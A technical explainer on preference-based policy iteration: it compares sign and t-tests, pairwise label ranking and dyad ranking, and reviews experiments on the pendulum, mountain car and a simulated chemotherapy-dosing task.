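Action a beats b in five of the nine equally likely combinations, because a's return of 9 beats all three of b's returns, while its returns of 2 and 4 each beat only b's return of 1. The three actions have the same average return, so a t-test finds no difference between them, apart from occasional false positives. The sign test has only an 11% chance of detecting any one of the three advantages with 10 pairs, but about a 99% chance with 1,000. More simulation therefore makes the training set more likely to contain all three preferences, which no ranking can satisfy together. The label ranker still produces an order by adding up votes.

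### What the method optimizes

With the t-test, PBPI aims to maximize the expected return, as conventional policy iteration does. The comparisons change which rollout results enter the training set, but the better action is still the one with the higher average return.

With the sign test, the goal is harder to identify. Weng and *Reinforcement Learning* both associate the 2012 work with a rule for comparing whole policies, in which the better policy is the one more likely to produce the better trajectory. The 2012 formal framework, however, compares policies by stochastic dominance. The algorithm does count wins, but only between actions in the same state, which can give a different result from comparing whole policies.

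Suppose that in only half of its trajectories, the agent chooses between the action that returns 10 or 0 and the action that always returns 1. The other half return 5 regardless of the policy.

| Policy | Returns over all trajectories |
|---|---|
| Chooses a | 10 (probability 0.2), 5 (0.5), 0 (0.3) |
| Chooses b | 5 (probability 0.5), 1 (0.5) |

PBPI starts its rollouts in the state where the agent has to choose, and there b beats a 60% of the time. But in comparisons of independent trajectories from the beginning, the policy that chooses a wins 45% of the pairs and loses 30%, with the rest tied. So the policy that PBPI picks by counting wins loses to the alternative by the same measure. This happens because counting wins lacks the consistency that Colaço Carr and colleagues require. Mixing both options with the same third outcome, here a return of 5, reverses the preference. The reversal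 disappears if the paired trajectories share the same random events up to the decision, since b then wins 30% of the pairs and a wins 20%.

The sign test therefore improves the chance of beating other actions from each sample state onwards, with the rest of the policy fixed. Even with these local improvements, the new policy may not win more often overall, and its expected return can fall. A policy that has stopped changing may not maximize its overall chance of winning or its expected return.

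Apart from ties, the two tests agree in the long run if one action stochastically dominates the other. For example, the ramps dominate the lifts if even the slowest trip by ramp is faster than any trip by lift. The tests also agree in a deterministic environment, where the action with the higher return wins every time.

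## Training the label ranker and choosing actions by it

At the end of a round, PBPI has action preferences only for the sample states. To get a policy that covers every state, it trains a label ranker, which maps each state to an ordering of the k available actions. *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, by Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, requires only some pairwise preferences for each training example, not a complete ordering, and allows these preferences to contradict each other. This suits PBPI because its tests leave some pairs undecided and occasionally record a false preference.

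### One model for each pair of actions

Fürnkranz and colleagues built their label ranker using *learning by pairwise comparison*, one of several possible methods. It trains a separate model for each pair of actions. The model for actions i and j takes a state and outputs a number f(i, j) between 0 and 1, the confidence that i is better than j in that state. Since f(j, i) = 1 − f(i, j), one model covers both orderings of a pair, so k actions require k(k − 1)/2 models.

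Suppose the delivery robot's state includes the time of day, and the rollouts at the junction give these results:

| Sample state | Corridor or lift | Corridor or ramp | Lift or ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Corridor | No clear difference | Ramp |
| Noon | No clear difference | Ramp | Ramp |
| Evening | Corridor | Corridor | No clear difference |

Each column provides the training data for one model, excluding states without a clear result. The corridor–ramp model, for example, learns only from noon and evening. Any binary classifier can serve as the model. Fürnkranz and colleagues used small neural networks for the pendulum and mountain car and logistic regression for the cancer simulation.

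The main alternative is to learn a numerical score for each action and adjust the scores until preferred actions score higher. Hüllermeier and colleagues argue that learning which of two options is better is typically easier. However, the predictions of models trained separately for these comparisons can be inconsistent with one another.

### From votes to an order

To rank the actions in a new state, the label ranker runs all the models and treats their outputs as votes. The total for action i is

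F(i) = Σ f(i, j), summed over all other actions j.

Let the corridor be action 1, the lift action 2 and the ramp action 3, and suppose the models output f(1, 2) = 0.8, f(1, 3) = 0.6 and f(2, 3) = 0.3.

| Action | Votes against 1 | Votes against 2 | Votes against 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (corridor) | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 (lift) | 0.2 | – | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 (ramp) | 0.4 | 0.7 | – | 1.1 |

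The order is 1, 3, 2, so the policy takes the corridor.

Voting also produces an order when the predictions form a cycle. Suppose the models score the corridor over the lift at 0.8, the lift over the ramp at 0.6, and the ramp over the corridor at 0.55. The totals are 1.25 for the corridor, 0.95 for the ramp and 0.8 for the lift. The resulting order (corridor, ramp, lift) contradicts two of the three predictions, while the order (corridor, lift, ramp) would contradict only one.

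The reason to accept this is that voting minimizes a different kind of error. An action's position in a ranking is 1 plus the number of actions above it. If f(i, j) is the true probability that i ranks above j, the expected position of action i is therefore

1 + Σ (1 − f(i, j)) = k − F(i).

Sorting by votes is the same as sorting by expected position. Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that this minimizes the expected sum of squared differences between predicted and true positions, the quantity behind Spearman's rank correlation. The proof assumes perfectly accurate probabilities, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. The same models could be used to find the ranking that minimizes the expected number of pairs in the wrong order, but this is NP-hard, so it becomes impractical with many actions.

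Neither kind of error quite fits PBPI, because its policy uses only the action in first place. Under voting, an action can win all its comparisons and still not come first. Suppose the corridor is clear on 55% of trips and takes 3 minutes, and otherwise takes 13, while the ramp always takes 6 and the lift always takes 9. If the models output the share of trips on which each action in a pair is the faster one, the corridor gets 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1 votes and the ramp gets 0.45 + 1 = 1.45. The ramp comes first, although the corridor is more likely to be faster. If the building removes the lift, which the robot would never take anyway, the corridor comes first with 0.55 votes to 0.45.

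The ramp is also faster on average here. If the crowded corridor took 9.5 minutes, the corridor would be faster on average, but the votes would be the same.

PBPI trains its models only on preferences that pass a significance test, so they don't learn these shares. With 10 pairs of rollouts and a one-sided sign test, the corridor beats the ramp significantly in about 10% of tests, and the ramp beats the corridor in about 3%. Roughly 78% of the recorded preferences between the two therefore favour the corridor. Models that fit this data well would give the corridor 1.57 votes and the ramp 1.22, so the corridor would rank first again. The test is meant to keep noise out of the training set, but it can also change which action the policy takes.

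### The cost of many actions

Training the models takes relatively little computation, despite their number, because each preference goes into the training set of only one model. The total number of training examples is n·d, where n is the number of sample states and d is the average number of preferences per state. If every state yields a complete ordering of 17 actions, d is 136. If the program compares only two actions per state, d is at most 1, however many actions there are.

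Splitting the data also saves time when a learning algorithm's training time grows faster than linearly with the number of examples. If training on n examples takes time proportional to n², the pairwise models together take at most about d·n², while a single model trained on all n·d preferences takes d²·n². With 17 actions and complete orderings, d is 136, so these become 136·n² and 18,496·n².

Memory is the greater obstacle because the program has to store every model, which means 136 models for 17 actions, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work that applied the technique to as many as 1,000 labels, but they advise against using the technique for very large action spaces. They recommend it where each state yields only a few preferences.

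Running the models also takes time, because a rollout uses the policy at every step. A full ranking by votes requires all k(k − 1)/2 outputs, but a policy needs only the winner. Park and Fürnkranz, in *Efficient Prediction Algorithms for Binary Decomposition Techniques*, describe a method that finds the same winner from a subset of the models. It counts the votes each action has lost. Once an action has completed all its comparisons and has lost fewer votes than any other action so far, no other action can win, because the others can only lose more votes. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, this takes about k·log k queries, or several hundred for 100 actions. The saving is not guaranteed, and Park and Fürnkranz report that the worst case for an earlier version is still quadratic.

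A continuous action, such as a force anywhere between −10 and 10 newtons, has no finite list of pairs, so the designer has to choose a limited number of levels. Seventeen levels require 136 models, one for each pair, but a machine with two motors, each with 17 levels, has 289 combinations and needs 41,616 models.

Data also becomes scarce. If the program compares one random pair of 17 actions in each of 100 states, the average model gets less than one training example. The corridor–ramp model can't learn from a comparison between the corridor and a slightly steeper ramp, because the method treats the two ramps as unrelated labels.

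### What the order leaves out

To explore using a ranking's next-best actions, Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest picking two actions and following the one that ranks higher. This favours promising actions more than random choice does, without always repeating the same one.

The vote totals can't replace Q-values, because they measure how consistently the models favour an action, not how much better it is. A lift that took 90 minutes instead of 9 could still receive the same 0.5 votes. Q-functions can also use the Bellman equation to pass information from one state to the states before it, and rankings have no equivalent.

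The missing sizes matter during training too. A standard classifier tries to get as many examples right as possible, so a mistake that costs a second counts as much as one that costs an hour. Suppose the ramp is 0.1 minutes faster than the corridor at nine junctions and 10 minutes slower at a tenth, and the features of the state don't allow the model to tell the junctions apart. The model has two options:

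| Order at all ten junctions | Wrong comparisons | Minutes lost over ten trips, one per junction |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp before corridor | 1 | 10 |
| Corridor before ramp | 9 | 0.9 |

Counting mistakes favours the first option, which loses eleven times as much time.

Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2010), in *Analysis of a Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithm*, avoid this by weighting each mistake by the value it loses. Their *direct policy iteration* uses the loss

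ℓ(s; π′) = max over a of Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(s, π′(s)),

where π is the current policy and π′ is the candidate for the next one. The loss is zero if π′ takes the best action and small if it takes one that is nearly as good. In the example, it selects the corridor. As Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2016) note in *Analysis of Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithms*, minimizing this loss amounts to maximizing the average Q-value of the chosen actions.

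The weighting also improves the theoretical guarantees. An earlier error bound for classification-based policy iteration depended on the smallest difference in value between the best action and any other. Since that difference can be arbitrarily small, the bound could be useless. The bound for direct policy iteration doesn't depend on it, because confusing two nearly equal actions loses almost no value. Lazaric and colleagues prove this for two actions and sketch an extension to more.

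Their analysis also suggests that, when the total number of rollouts is fixed, it is better to run one rollout per action in as many states as possible, since errors in individual estimates average out across states. PBPI can't do this in its usual form, because its significance test needs several rollouts of each action to compare actions in a state.

The tests partly protect PBPI from the problem of unweighted errors. With 20 rollouts per action and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a one-sided t-test at the 0.05 level detects an advantage of 0.1 minutes only about 7% of the time, but detects an advantage of 10 minutes practically always. Most unimportant comparisons therefore never enter the training set. However, this protection weakens as the estimates improve. With 10,000 rollouts per action, the test detects the small advantage about 97% of the time, and the nine trivial comparisons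 outweigh the important one.

Using a separate model for each pair of actions also limits the effect of errors, because mistakes in comparing two bad actions don't affect the model that compares the two best. Those mistakes can still influence the final ranking through the votes.

On the pendulum and mountain car problems, PBPI could have weighted each preference by the difference in average return, but the cancer simulation has no returns to use. The objection that PBPI ignores the size of mistakes is therefore strongest for problems that already have numerical rewards. In other problems, this limitation is one consequence of learning without such rewards.

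### Describing actions by their features

The other weakness is that the label ranker treats similar actions as unrelated labels. Schäfer (2018), in *Dyad Ranking with Generalized Plackett-Luce Models*, addresses this without using rewards by replacing the label ranker with a *dyad ranker*. A dyad is a pair of feature vectors, here one describing a state and one an action. Schäfer developed the approach with Hüllermeier and kept the rest of the policy iteration loop much the same.

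His basic version gives action a in state s the score sᵀWa. This multiplies each feature of the state by each feature of the action, weights the products by the entries of a matrix W, and adds them up. The probability that action a ranks first is

P(a | s) = exp(sᵀWa) / Σ exp(sᵀWa′), summed over all available actions a′.

For a cart that has to balance a pole, the only feature of the state might be the pole's lean to the right, and the only feature of the action the push to the right. If the learned weight is 1 and the lean is 1, pushes of −1, 0 and 1 score −1, 0 and 1, and their probabilities of ranking first are 9%, 24% and 67%. The same weight gives a score to a push of 0.5, even if the program has never tried it. The number of weights depends on the number of features, so ranking 17 actions takes no more weights than ranking three.

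The agent can explore by choosing each action with the model's predicted probability that it ranks first. The probabilities also show where the model is uncertain. In a test on the pendulum, Schäfer skipped rollouts when the model was confident, and his results suggest that this reduces the amount of simulation. The drawback is that the method again gives every action a numerical score, although it fits the score to preferences instead of rewards.

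The basic version also restricts how actions can be ranked. If force is the only feature of an action, the score rises or falls steadily with the force, so the strongest push in one direction always ranks first. That may be enough for balancing a pole, but it rules out a policy that prefers a gentle push. To allow one, the designer can add features such as the square of the force, or use Schäfer's second version, in which a neural network learns to combine the features.

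Schäfer compared the basic version of dyad ranking with learning by pairwise comparison on the pendulum and mountain car problems, with 17 actions in each. He used 100 sample states for the pendulum and 50 for the car, and varied how many actions the program compared in each state. Pairwise comparison did slightly better when the program compared all 17 actions, but dyad ranking did better on both problems when it compared only two or three random actions.

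The amount of data per model explains this pattern. With all 17 actions per state, each pairwise model can get an example from every sample state. With two actions per state, the 136 pairwise models share at most 100 examples on the pendulum and 50 on the mountain car, while the dyad ranker uses every example to fit a single matrix.

Schäfer reports those results as curves, but numerical scores are available for a related experiment outside reinforcement learning. The task was to rank 72 settings of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, by how short a route each found in travelling salesman problems. The scores below are Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order.

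| Settings ranked per training problem (average) | Training problems | Dyad ranking, basic version | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.727 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.777 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.783 | 0.620 |
| 30 | 120 | 0.786 | 0.787 |

In the first row, there are about 300 comparisons for training 2,556 pairwise models, so most models have no data. In the last row, each model has about 20 examples, and dyad ranking no longer has an advantage.

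Dyad ranking can also rank actions that were absent from training, which a label ranker cannot do. When Schäfer left one of the 72 settings out of the training data, the error in its predicted position barely changed. For one setting, it rose from 6.5 places to 6.8. These cases were easy because the settings formed a grid and most of the missing setting's neighbours remained. In the mountain car task, he trained a policy with one set of actions, then tested it with a simulated motor that had lost some of its power levels and another that had gained stronger ones. The car reached the goal with both, but he shows this for only one starting state.

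In a third application, Schäfer used the neural network version to repair damaged images by choosing a sequence of operations, such as changing the brightness. A program, standing in for a human judge, ranked the results by their similarity to the undamaged originals. The error fell over nine rounds of training. However, he encoded each combination of operation and strength as a separate category, so the encoding didn't capture the similarity between two brightness settings. The experiment shows that the policy iteration loop can work on such a task, but it doesn't test the main advantage of dyad ranking.

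Pairwise comparison performs well when the labels have no informative features. Schäfer ranked five methods by accuracy on 16 benchmark datasets of this kind. Pairwise comparison and the neural network version of dyad ranking tied for the best average rank, 2.0, while the basic version of dyad ranking averaged 3.1.

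## Tests on the pendulum and mountain car problems

Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested PBPI on two standard control problems: balancing a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley. Both have numerical rewards, so neither requires a method that learns from comparisons. They chose these problems because classification-based policy iteration needs such rewards, and they wanted to see which method makes better use of the same simulations. Cheng and colleagues had reported the main results in 2011, and the 2012 paper added measurements of how much data each method could use. Wirth and Fürnkranz used both problems again in *EPMC*.

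### Two control problems

The problems and the criteria for success come from Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis. In the *inverted pendulum* problem, a pole stands on a cart and falls over unless the program keeps pushing the cart in the correct direction. The pole is 50 cm long and weighs 2 kg, and the cart weighs 9 kg. Every tenth of a second, the program pushes the cart left or right with a force of 50 newtons, or applies no force. The state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the reward is 1 for every step on which the pole is above the horizontal. A policy succeeds if it balances the pole for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds.

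In the *mountain car* problem, a car's engine is too weak to drive it straight out of a valley, so the car has to go up one side, roll back and use the momentum to climb the other. The actions are full throttle forwards, full throttle backwards and no throttle, and the state consists of the car's position and velocity. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal. A successful policy gets there in fewer than 75 steps.

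Fürnkranz and colleagues also created versions with 5, 9 and 17 actions, spaced evenly between the two extremes. If the extremes are −1 and 1, the five actions are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They added random noise between −0.2 and 0.2 to every action, because otherwise all rollouts of an action from the same state would be identical. With nine actions on the same scale, neighbouring actions are only 0.25 apart, so the noise can make the weaker of two pushes stronger than the other.

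### Three ways to use the same rollouts

The experiment compared three methods. All of them ran rollouts for every action in each sample state and applied a t-test to the average returns, but they turned the results into different training data:

- The *classifier* (API in the papers) learned the best action in each state where one action was significantly better than all the others.
- *Pairwise approximate policy iteration* (PAPI) used the same states, but learned a comparison between the best action and each of the others.
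- PBPI learned every comparison with a significant result, whether or not the state had a clear best action.

If a state has five actions and one is clearly best, the classifier gets one label, PAPI gets four comparisons and PBPI gets up to ten.

PBPI differs from the classifier in its data and in its model, which has a separate neural network for each pair of actions instead of a single network. PAPI separates the effects of these two differences by combining the classifier's data with PBPI's type of model. A difference in results between PAPI and the classifier must therefore come from the model, and a difference between PAPI and PBPI must come from the data.

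All the networks were multilayer perceptrons with the default settings of Weka, a machine learning toolkit. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 sample states, the same five values for the number of rollouts per action, and three significance levels. They ran each of the 75 combinations ten times, for a total of 750 runs per method for each problem and number of actions.

Sample states for the pendulum came from applying up to 100 random actions to an upright pole, starting again if the pole fell. For the mountain car, positions and velocities were drawn uniformly from the possible range. Rollouts were undiscounted and lasted at most 1,500 steps on the pendulum and 1,000 on the mountain car. Each new policy was evaluated in 100 simulations from the usual starting state.

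### Success rates with more actions

The main measure was the share of runs that produced a successful policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues plotted this share against the number of simulated actions a run needed. A point at 1 million actions and 60%, for example, would mean that 60% of the 750 runs succeeded using at most 1 million actions each.

As Fürnkranz and colleagues added actions, the maximum success rates of the classifier and PAPI fell while PBPI's stayed roughly constant, leaving PBPI clearly ahead. PBPI also typically needed fewer simulated actions to reach a given success rate. PAPI also trains a separate network for each pair of actions, so PBPI's advantage must come from its additional comparisons.

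These success rates are averages over all 75 combinations of settings, including some with very little data. A rate of 60% could mean that every combination worked 60% of the time, or that 45 combinations always worked and 30 never did. The averages therefore show how well a method performs with untuned settings, but not how well the classifier would have done with its best settings.

Counting simulated actions instead of rollouts also affects the two problems differently. A poor policy soon drops the pole, while a good one can keep a rollout going for all 1,500 steps, so rollouts take more actions as the policy improves. On the mountain car, better policies make rollouts shorter.

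### How much data each method could use

The 2012 paper reports how often each method could learn something from a sample state. It also reports the share of all possible comparisons that became training data, counting each of the classifier's labels as a comparison with every other action. The figures cover three, five and nine actions:

| Problem | Actions | Usable states, classifier and PAPI | Usable states, PBPI | Usable comparisons, classifier and PAPI | Usable comparisons, PBPI |
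|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

The classifier loses states when the pushes are divided more finely, because the best push often has a neighbour that does almost as well. Its share of usable comparisons would fall even if every state had a clear winner. A winner among k actions gives k − 1 comparisons out of k(k − 1)/2, which is a share of 2/k. The classifier's share is therefore at most 67% with three actions, 40% with five and 22% with nine. PBPI has no such limit, and its share falls only slightly, as more pairs become too similar to separate.

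PBPI's share of usable states rises with the number of actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues explain that each larger set of actions contains the smaller ones, so a clear difference between two of the original three actions remains when there are nine. Chance may also contribute, because a state can count as usable even if it provides only a false preference. If all the actions in a state are equally good and the program tests each pair in both directions at the 0.05 level, at least one comparison comes out significant in about 23% of such states with three actions and 78% with nine.

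Fewer states were usable for either method on the mountain car. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis observed that the first action there usually changes the return by no more than 1, which is hard to detect. Poor policies add to the problem, because every rollout that fails to reach the goal within 1,000 steps has a return of −1,000, whatever its first action was. If every rollout from a state fails, even PBPI can't learn anything from that state.

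Much of the decline in the classifier's success rate probably comes from the two-fifths of combinations that used only 10 or 20 sample states. With nine actions and 10 sample states, the classifier gets an average of fewer than three labels per round on the pendulum and one or two on the mountain car. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis had found that the number of training examples was the most important setting in their own experiments, and that below a certain number none of their algorithms found a good policy.

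On the pendulum with nine actions, PBPI gets about 20 comparisons per sample state and PAPI gets about two. The difference is ninefold because PBPI can use 2.8 times as many states and gets 3.2 times as many comparisons from each usable state. The experiment doesn't show which of these factors matters more for success. Fürnkranz and colleagues credit the comparisons between lower-ranked actions, but much of the benefit could come from states in which several actions tie for first place. Training PBPI only on states with a clear winner would have helped to separate these explanations.

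### Comparing only two actions in each state

In a further experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues picked two actions at random in each sample state and ran rollouts only for those. This leaves rollouts for other states, so they tested three rollout budgets. They published results for the pendulum with five actions and describe those for the other versions as quite similar.

The table works out the budgets for a full evaluation of 100 states with 20 rollouts per action:

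| Version | Sample states | Rollouts per round | Maximum number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five actions | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Two actions, same number of states | 100 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Two actions, same number of rollouts | 250 | 10,000 | 250 |
| Two actions, same number of comparisons | 1,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 |

All three versions that evaluated only two actions could learn successful policies, but they needed more simulated actions than full evaluation to reach the same success rate. Full evaluation needed fewer because it uses each set of rollouts in several comparisons. For the same number of rollouts, evaluating all k actions gives up to k − 1 times as many comparisons as evaluating two, so up to 4 times as many with five actions and up to 16 with 17.

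Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate this with an example that understates the difference. In their example, evaluating one state fully gives 10 comparisons, while evaluating two actions in each of five states gives 5. But the five states require rollouts for ten actions, enough to evaluate two states fully and obtain 20 comparisons.

When they plotted success against the number of comparisons instead, they found no clear difference between the versions. Sharing rollouts among comparisons from the same state therefore seems to have done little harm on this problem. It could have made those comparisons less useful than ones from many different states, because comparisons that share rollouts also share their errors.

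It is therefore better to evaluate every action in each state if simulation is the limiting factor. If comparisons are the limiting factor, for example because a person has to make them, comparing two actions per state is about as efficient and covers more of the state space. Choosing the pairs at random is inefficient, since four of the ten possible pairs are neighbouring forces, which are the hardest to tell apart. Fürnkranz and colleagues left better ways of choosing pairs for future work.

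### How strong was the competition?

Fürnkranz and colleagues added actions in a way that favours PBPI. The new actions are intermediate strengths of the same push, so near-ties are common, and the classifier handles those worst. The results might differ in a problem with nine distinct actions, such as opening a door or picking up a tool, if one action were usually much better than the rest.

The extra actions also aren't necessary, because every larger set contains the original three, and a policy that succeeds with three actions is still available with 17. Someone using the classifier could remove the intermediate levels. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues note in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) that simple policies such as *bang-bang* control, which switches between extreme actions, can perform quite well in many control problems. The experiment shows that PBPI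 can handle a large set of similar actions, but it doesn't include a problem that requires one.

A less strict test might have helped the classifier too. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis used a different test and found that its strictness made little difference. On the mountain car, they usually obtained good policies even when they allowed up to a 0.5 probability of picking the wrong action as best. They suggest that this worked because the problems involve little randomness and a classifier can smooth over some wrong labels. Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't test a classifier trained on the apparent best action in every sample state, which could have used all the states.

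The direct policy iteration of Lazaric and colleagues also keeps all the states, but weights each mistake by the value it loses. Near-ties then have little influence on the policy, so the program doesn't need to filter them out. Farahmand and colleagues use the same weighting, but allow any method of estimating values in place of rollouts, including methods that generalize from one state to another. Separate rollouts in each state don't generalize in this way, so they use data inefficiently.

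Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss direct policy iteration but don't compare PBPI with it. It would have been harder to beat than the plain classifier, because the pendulum and mountain car problems supply the numerical returns it needs. The results support the claim that a classifier limited to clear winners wastes information, but they don't show that learning from comparisons is better than using the size of the differences in return when a numerical reward is available.

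### Comparisons computed from rewards

A program made all the comparisons in this experiment by applying t-tests to the numerical returns of rollouts, but PBPI's label ranker received only the results of those comparisons. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently PBPI uses rollouts and provides little evidence about learning from human judgements.

Replacing the program with a person would take many judgements. With nine actions, each state has 36 pairs of actions to compare. If the person compared ten pairs of trajectories for each pair of actions, as a sign test would require, one state would take 360 judgements. Even with 10 sample states, the smallest number in the experiment, each round would take 3,600 judgements, and PBPI starts each round with an empty training set.

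People would also make different mistakes from the program. Its comparisons are wrong only when a small sample of rollouts happens to be misleading, and more rollouts correct this. A person watching two trips by the mountain car might not notice that one took 70 steps and the other 71, however often they watched. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found in *PB²* that existing preference-based methods perform substantially worse when the evaluator makes errors on similar trajectories. Dividing one control into 17 levels produces many similar trajectories.

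Researchers still use computed preferences, partly because they can then measure performance against a known goal. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), for instance, evaluates its method with preferences derived from a handcrafted reward for each trajectory.

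## A cancer therapy simulation without a numerical reward

The pendulum and mountain car problems came with numerical rewards, but in Cheng and colleagues' second case study, someone has to invent them. The task is to decide how much chemotherapy a cancer patient should receive each month. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but makes the patient more unwell, and either a large tumour or severe side effects can be fatal.

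### The simulated patient

Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009), created the simulated patient, who has a generic cancer and not a specific one. Two numbers describe the patient's condition: the tumour size Y and the toxicity X, which measures how unwell the patient is. At the start of month t, the program chooses a dose D between 0 and 1. A month later, the patient's condition is

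Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ + 0.15·max(Xₜ, X₀) − 1.2·(Dₜ − 0.5)

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + 0.1·max(Yₜ, Y₀) + 1.2·(Dₜ − 0.5)

Toxicity makes the tumour grow faster, and the tumour adds to the toxicity. A dose above 0.5 shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity by the same amount, while a dose below 0.5 does the opposite. Once the tumour size reaches 0, the patient is cured and the tumour never returns.

The patient can die in any month. The probability of death is 1 − exp(−λ), where the hazard rate λ = exp(Y + X − 4) depends on the patient's condition at the end of the month.

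Take a patient with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. With a dose of 0.1, the tumour grows to 1.5 + 0.15·0.5 + 1.2·0.4 = 2.055, and toxicity falls to 0.5 + 0.1·1.5 − 1.2·0.4 = 0.17. The maximum dose has the opposite effect:

| Dose | Tumour size after a month | Toxicity after a month | Sum | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.055 | 0.17 | 2.225 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 0.975 | 1.25 | 2.225 | 16% |

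The dose cancels out when one adds the two equations, so as long as the tumour is still there, the choice of dose does not change the risk of death in the same month.

Doses affect later months, mainly because a cured patient can recover from the side effects without the tumour growing back. For a patient with a tumour size of 1.05 and a toxicity of 0.30, Zhao and colleagues' program learned to give doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, which eliminated the tumour, and then almost nothing for three months. According to the equations, toxicity peaks at 2.1 in the third month and then falls to 0.7. The patient has a 59% chance of surviving all six months, compared with 43% on a constant dose of 0.4.

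### Eight scores and four thresholds

Zhao and colleagues used Q-learning, which requires a numerical reward for every month. They set the reward to −60 if the patient died. Otherwise, they added two scores:

- for toxicity, 5 if it fell by at least 0.5, −5 if it rose by at least 0.5, and 0 in between
- for the tumour, 15 if it was gone, 5 if it shrank by at least 0.5, −5 if it grew by at least 0.5, and 0 in between

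This reward has eight scores and four thresholds. If the patient in the table survives the month, the low dose earns −5 because the tumour has grown by 0.555. The maximum dose earns 0 because the points for the smaller tumour offset those for the higher toxicity. With thresholds of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the low dose would earn 0 and the maximum dose −5, and the patient's condition gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

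The −60 also determines how heavily death weighs against the other outcomes. If we ignore later months, a program that maximizes this reward will accept a risk of death of up to 7.7% to earn 5 points instead of none. With a penalty of 600, the limit would be only 0.8%.

Fürnkranz and colleagues object that such a reward function is extremely hard to specify in medicine and always open to debate. They add that Zhao and colleagues themselves noticed how strongly the numbers influence the results. The 2009 paper is more cautious, calling the choice of reward function crucial but the effect of changing these particular numbers unclear and in need of investigation.

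### Ranking patients instead of scoring them

Cheng and colleagues replaced the scores with three rules for comparing trajectories:

1. If the patient survives in only one of them, that one is better.
2. If the patient dies in both, they are incomparable.
3. If the patient survives in both, one is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity during the six months is no higher and its final tumour is no larger.

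Under the third rule, many treatments that a patient survives are incomparable. The patient who received high doses followed by low ones ended with no tumour but had a peak toxicity of 2.1. On a constant dose of 0.4, the same patient would end with a tumour size of 2.1 and a peak toxicity of 0.5. If the patient survives both treatments, the rule ranks neither above the other.

Fürnkranz and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients for training, whose initial tumour size and toxicity were random numbers between 0 and 2. The available doses were 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. PBPI applied its sign test to 10 pairs of trajectories for each pair of doses. Because the label ranker used logistic regression, each of its six models divided the possible combinations of tumour size and toxicity with a straight line and favoured one dose on each side.

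The paper leaves out a dose of 0 because doctors commonly continue some chemotherapy to prevent a relapse. But tumours never return in this simulation, so treating a cured patient only adds toxicity.

Many of the simulated comparisons have no winner. Xu, Kamra and Liu simulated the same disease in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and compared two treatments for each patient by survival alone. About a fifth of the pairs had a winner, because the patient usually died under both treatments or survived both. At that rate, 10 pairs would produce two wins or losses on average, but the sign test needs at least four wins, even with no losses. The third rule can decide some more pairs, but only when the patient survives both treatments. PBPI therefore probably learned nothing from many of its comparisons and relied on having 1,000 patients.

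### Results on 200 new patients

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the learned policy on 200 new simulated patients. They compared it with four policies that each gave a fixed dose and one that chose a dose at random each month. For each policy, they plotted average peak toxicity against average final tumour size.

None of the six policies was better than another on both measures. This is weak evidence that the learned policy is good, because no policy beat the random one on both measures either. The policy of giving everyone the maximum dose is also unbeaten, because no other policy shrinks tumours as much.

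A stricter test is whether a policy can beat mixtures of constant doses. If a clinic gives half its patients a dose of 0.4 and the other half 0.7, its average results lie midway between those of the two doses. On the plot, all such mixtures fill the *convex hull* of the constant policies, the area enclosed by straight lines between their points. The random policy was inside the hull, so some mixture did better on both measures. No mixture could match the learned policy on both, because it was outside the hull, so it must have gained something by adapting the dose to the patient's condition.

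Fürnkranz and colleagues also calculated each patient's probability of surviving the whole treatment and ranked the policies by it. The learned policy had the best average rank, and the differences were statistically significant at the 0.05 level. They published only the ranks, which don't show how many more patients would survive.

This second measure was not in the 2011 conference paper. It suits a method that puts survival first, but a significance test is less convincing if researchers choose the measure after seeing other results from the same experiment.

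### The missing comparison with numerical rewards

The experiment didn't include the policy that Zhao and colleagues had learned from numerical rewards, so it can't show that comparisons work better. The results in the 2009 paper suggest that this policy would have passed the same tests. These are its averages for 200 simulated patients after six months:

| Policy | Tumour size | Toxicity | Probability of survival |
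|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 4.74 | −0.41 | 24% |
| Always 0.4 | 2.65 | 1.22 | 38% |
| Always 0.7 | 1.20 | 3.02 | 28% |
| Always 1.0 | 0.26 | 5.14 | 0.3% |
| Learned from numerical rewards | 1.99 | 1.28 | 44% |

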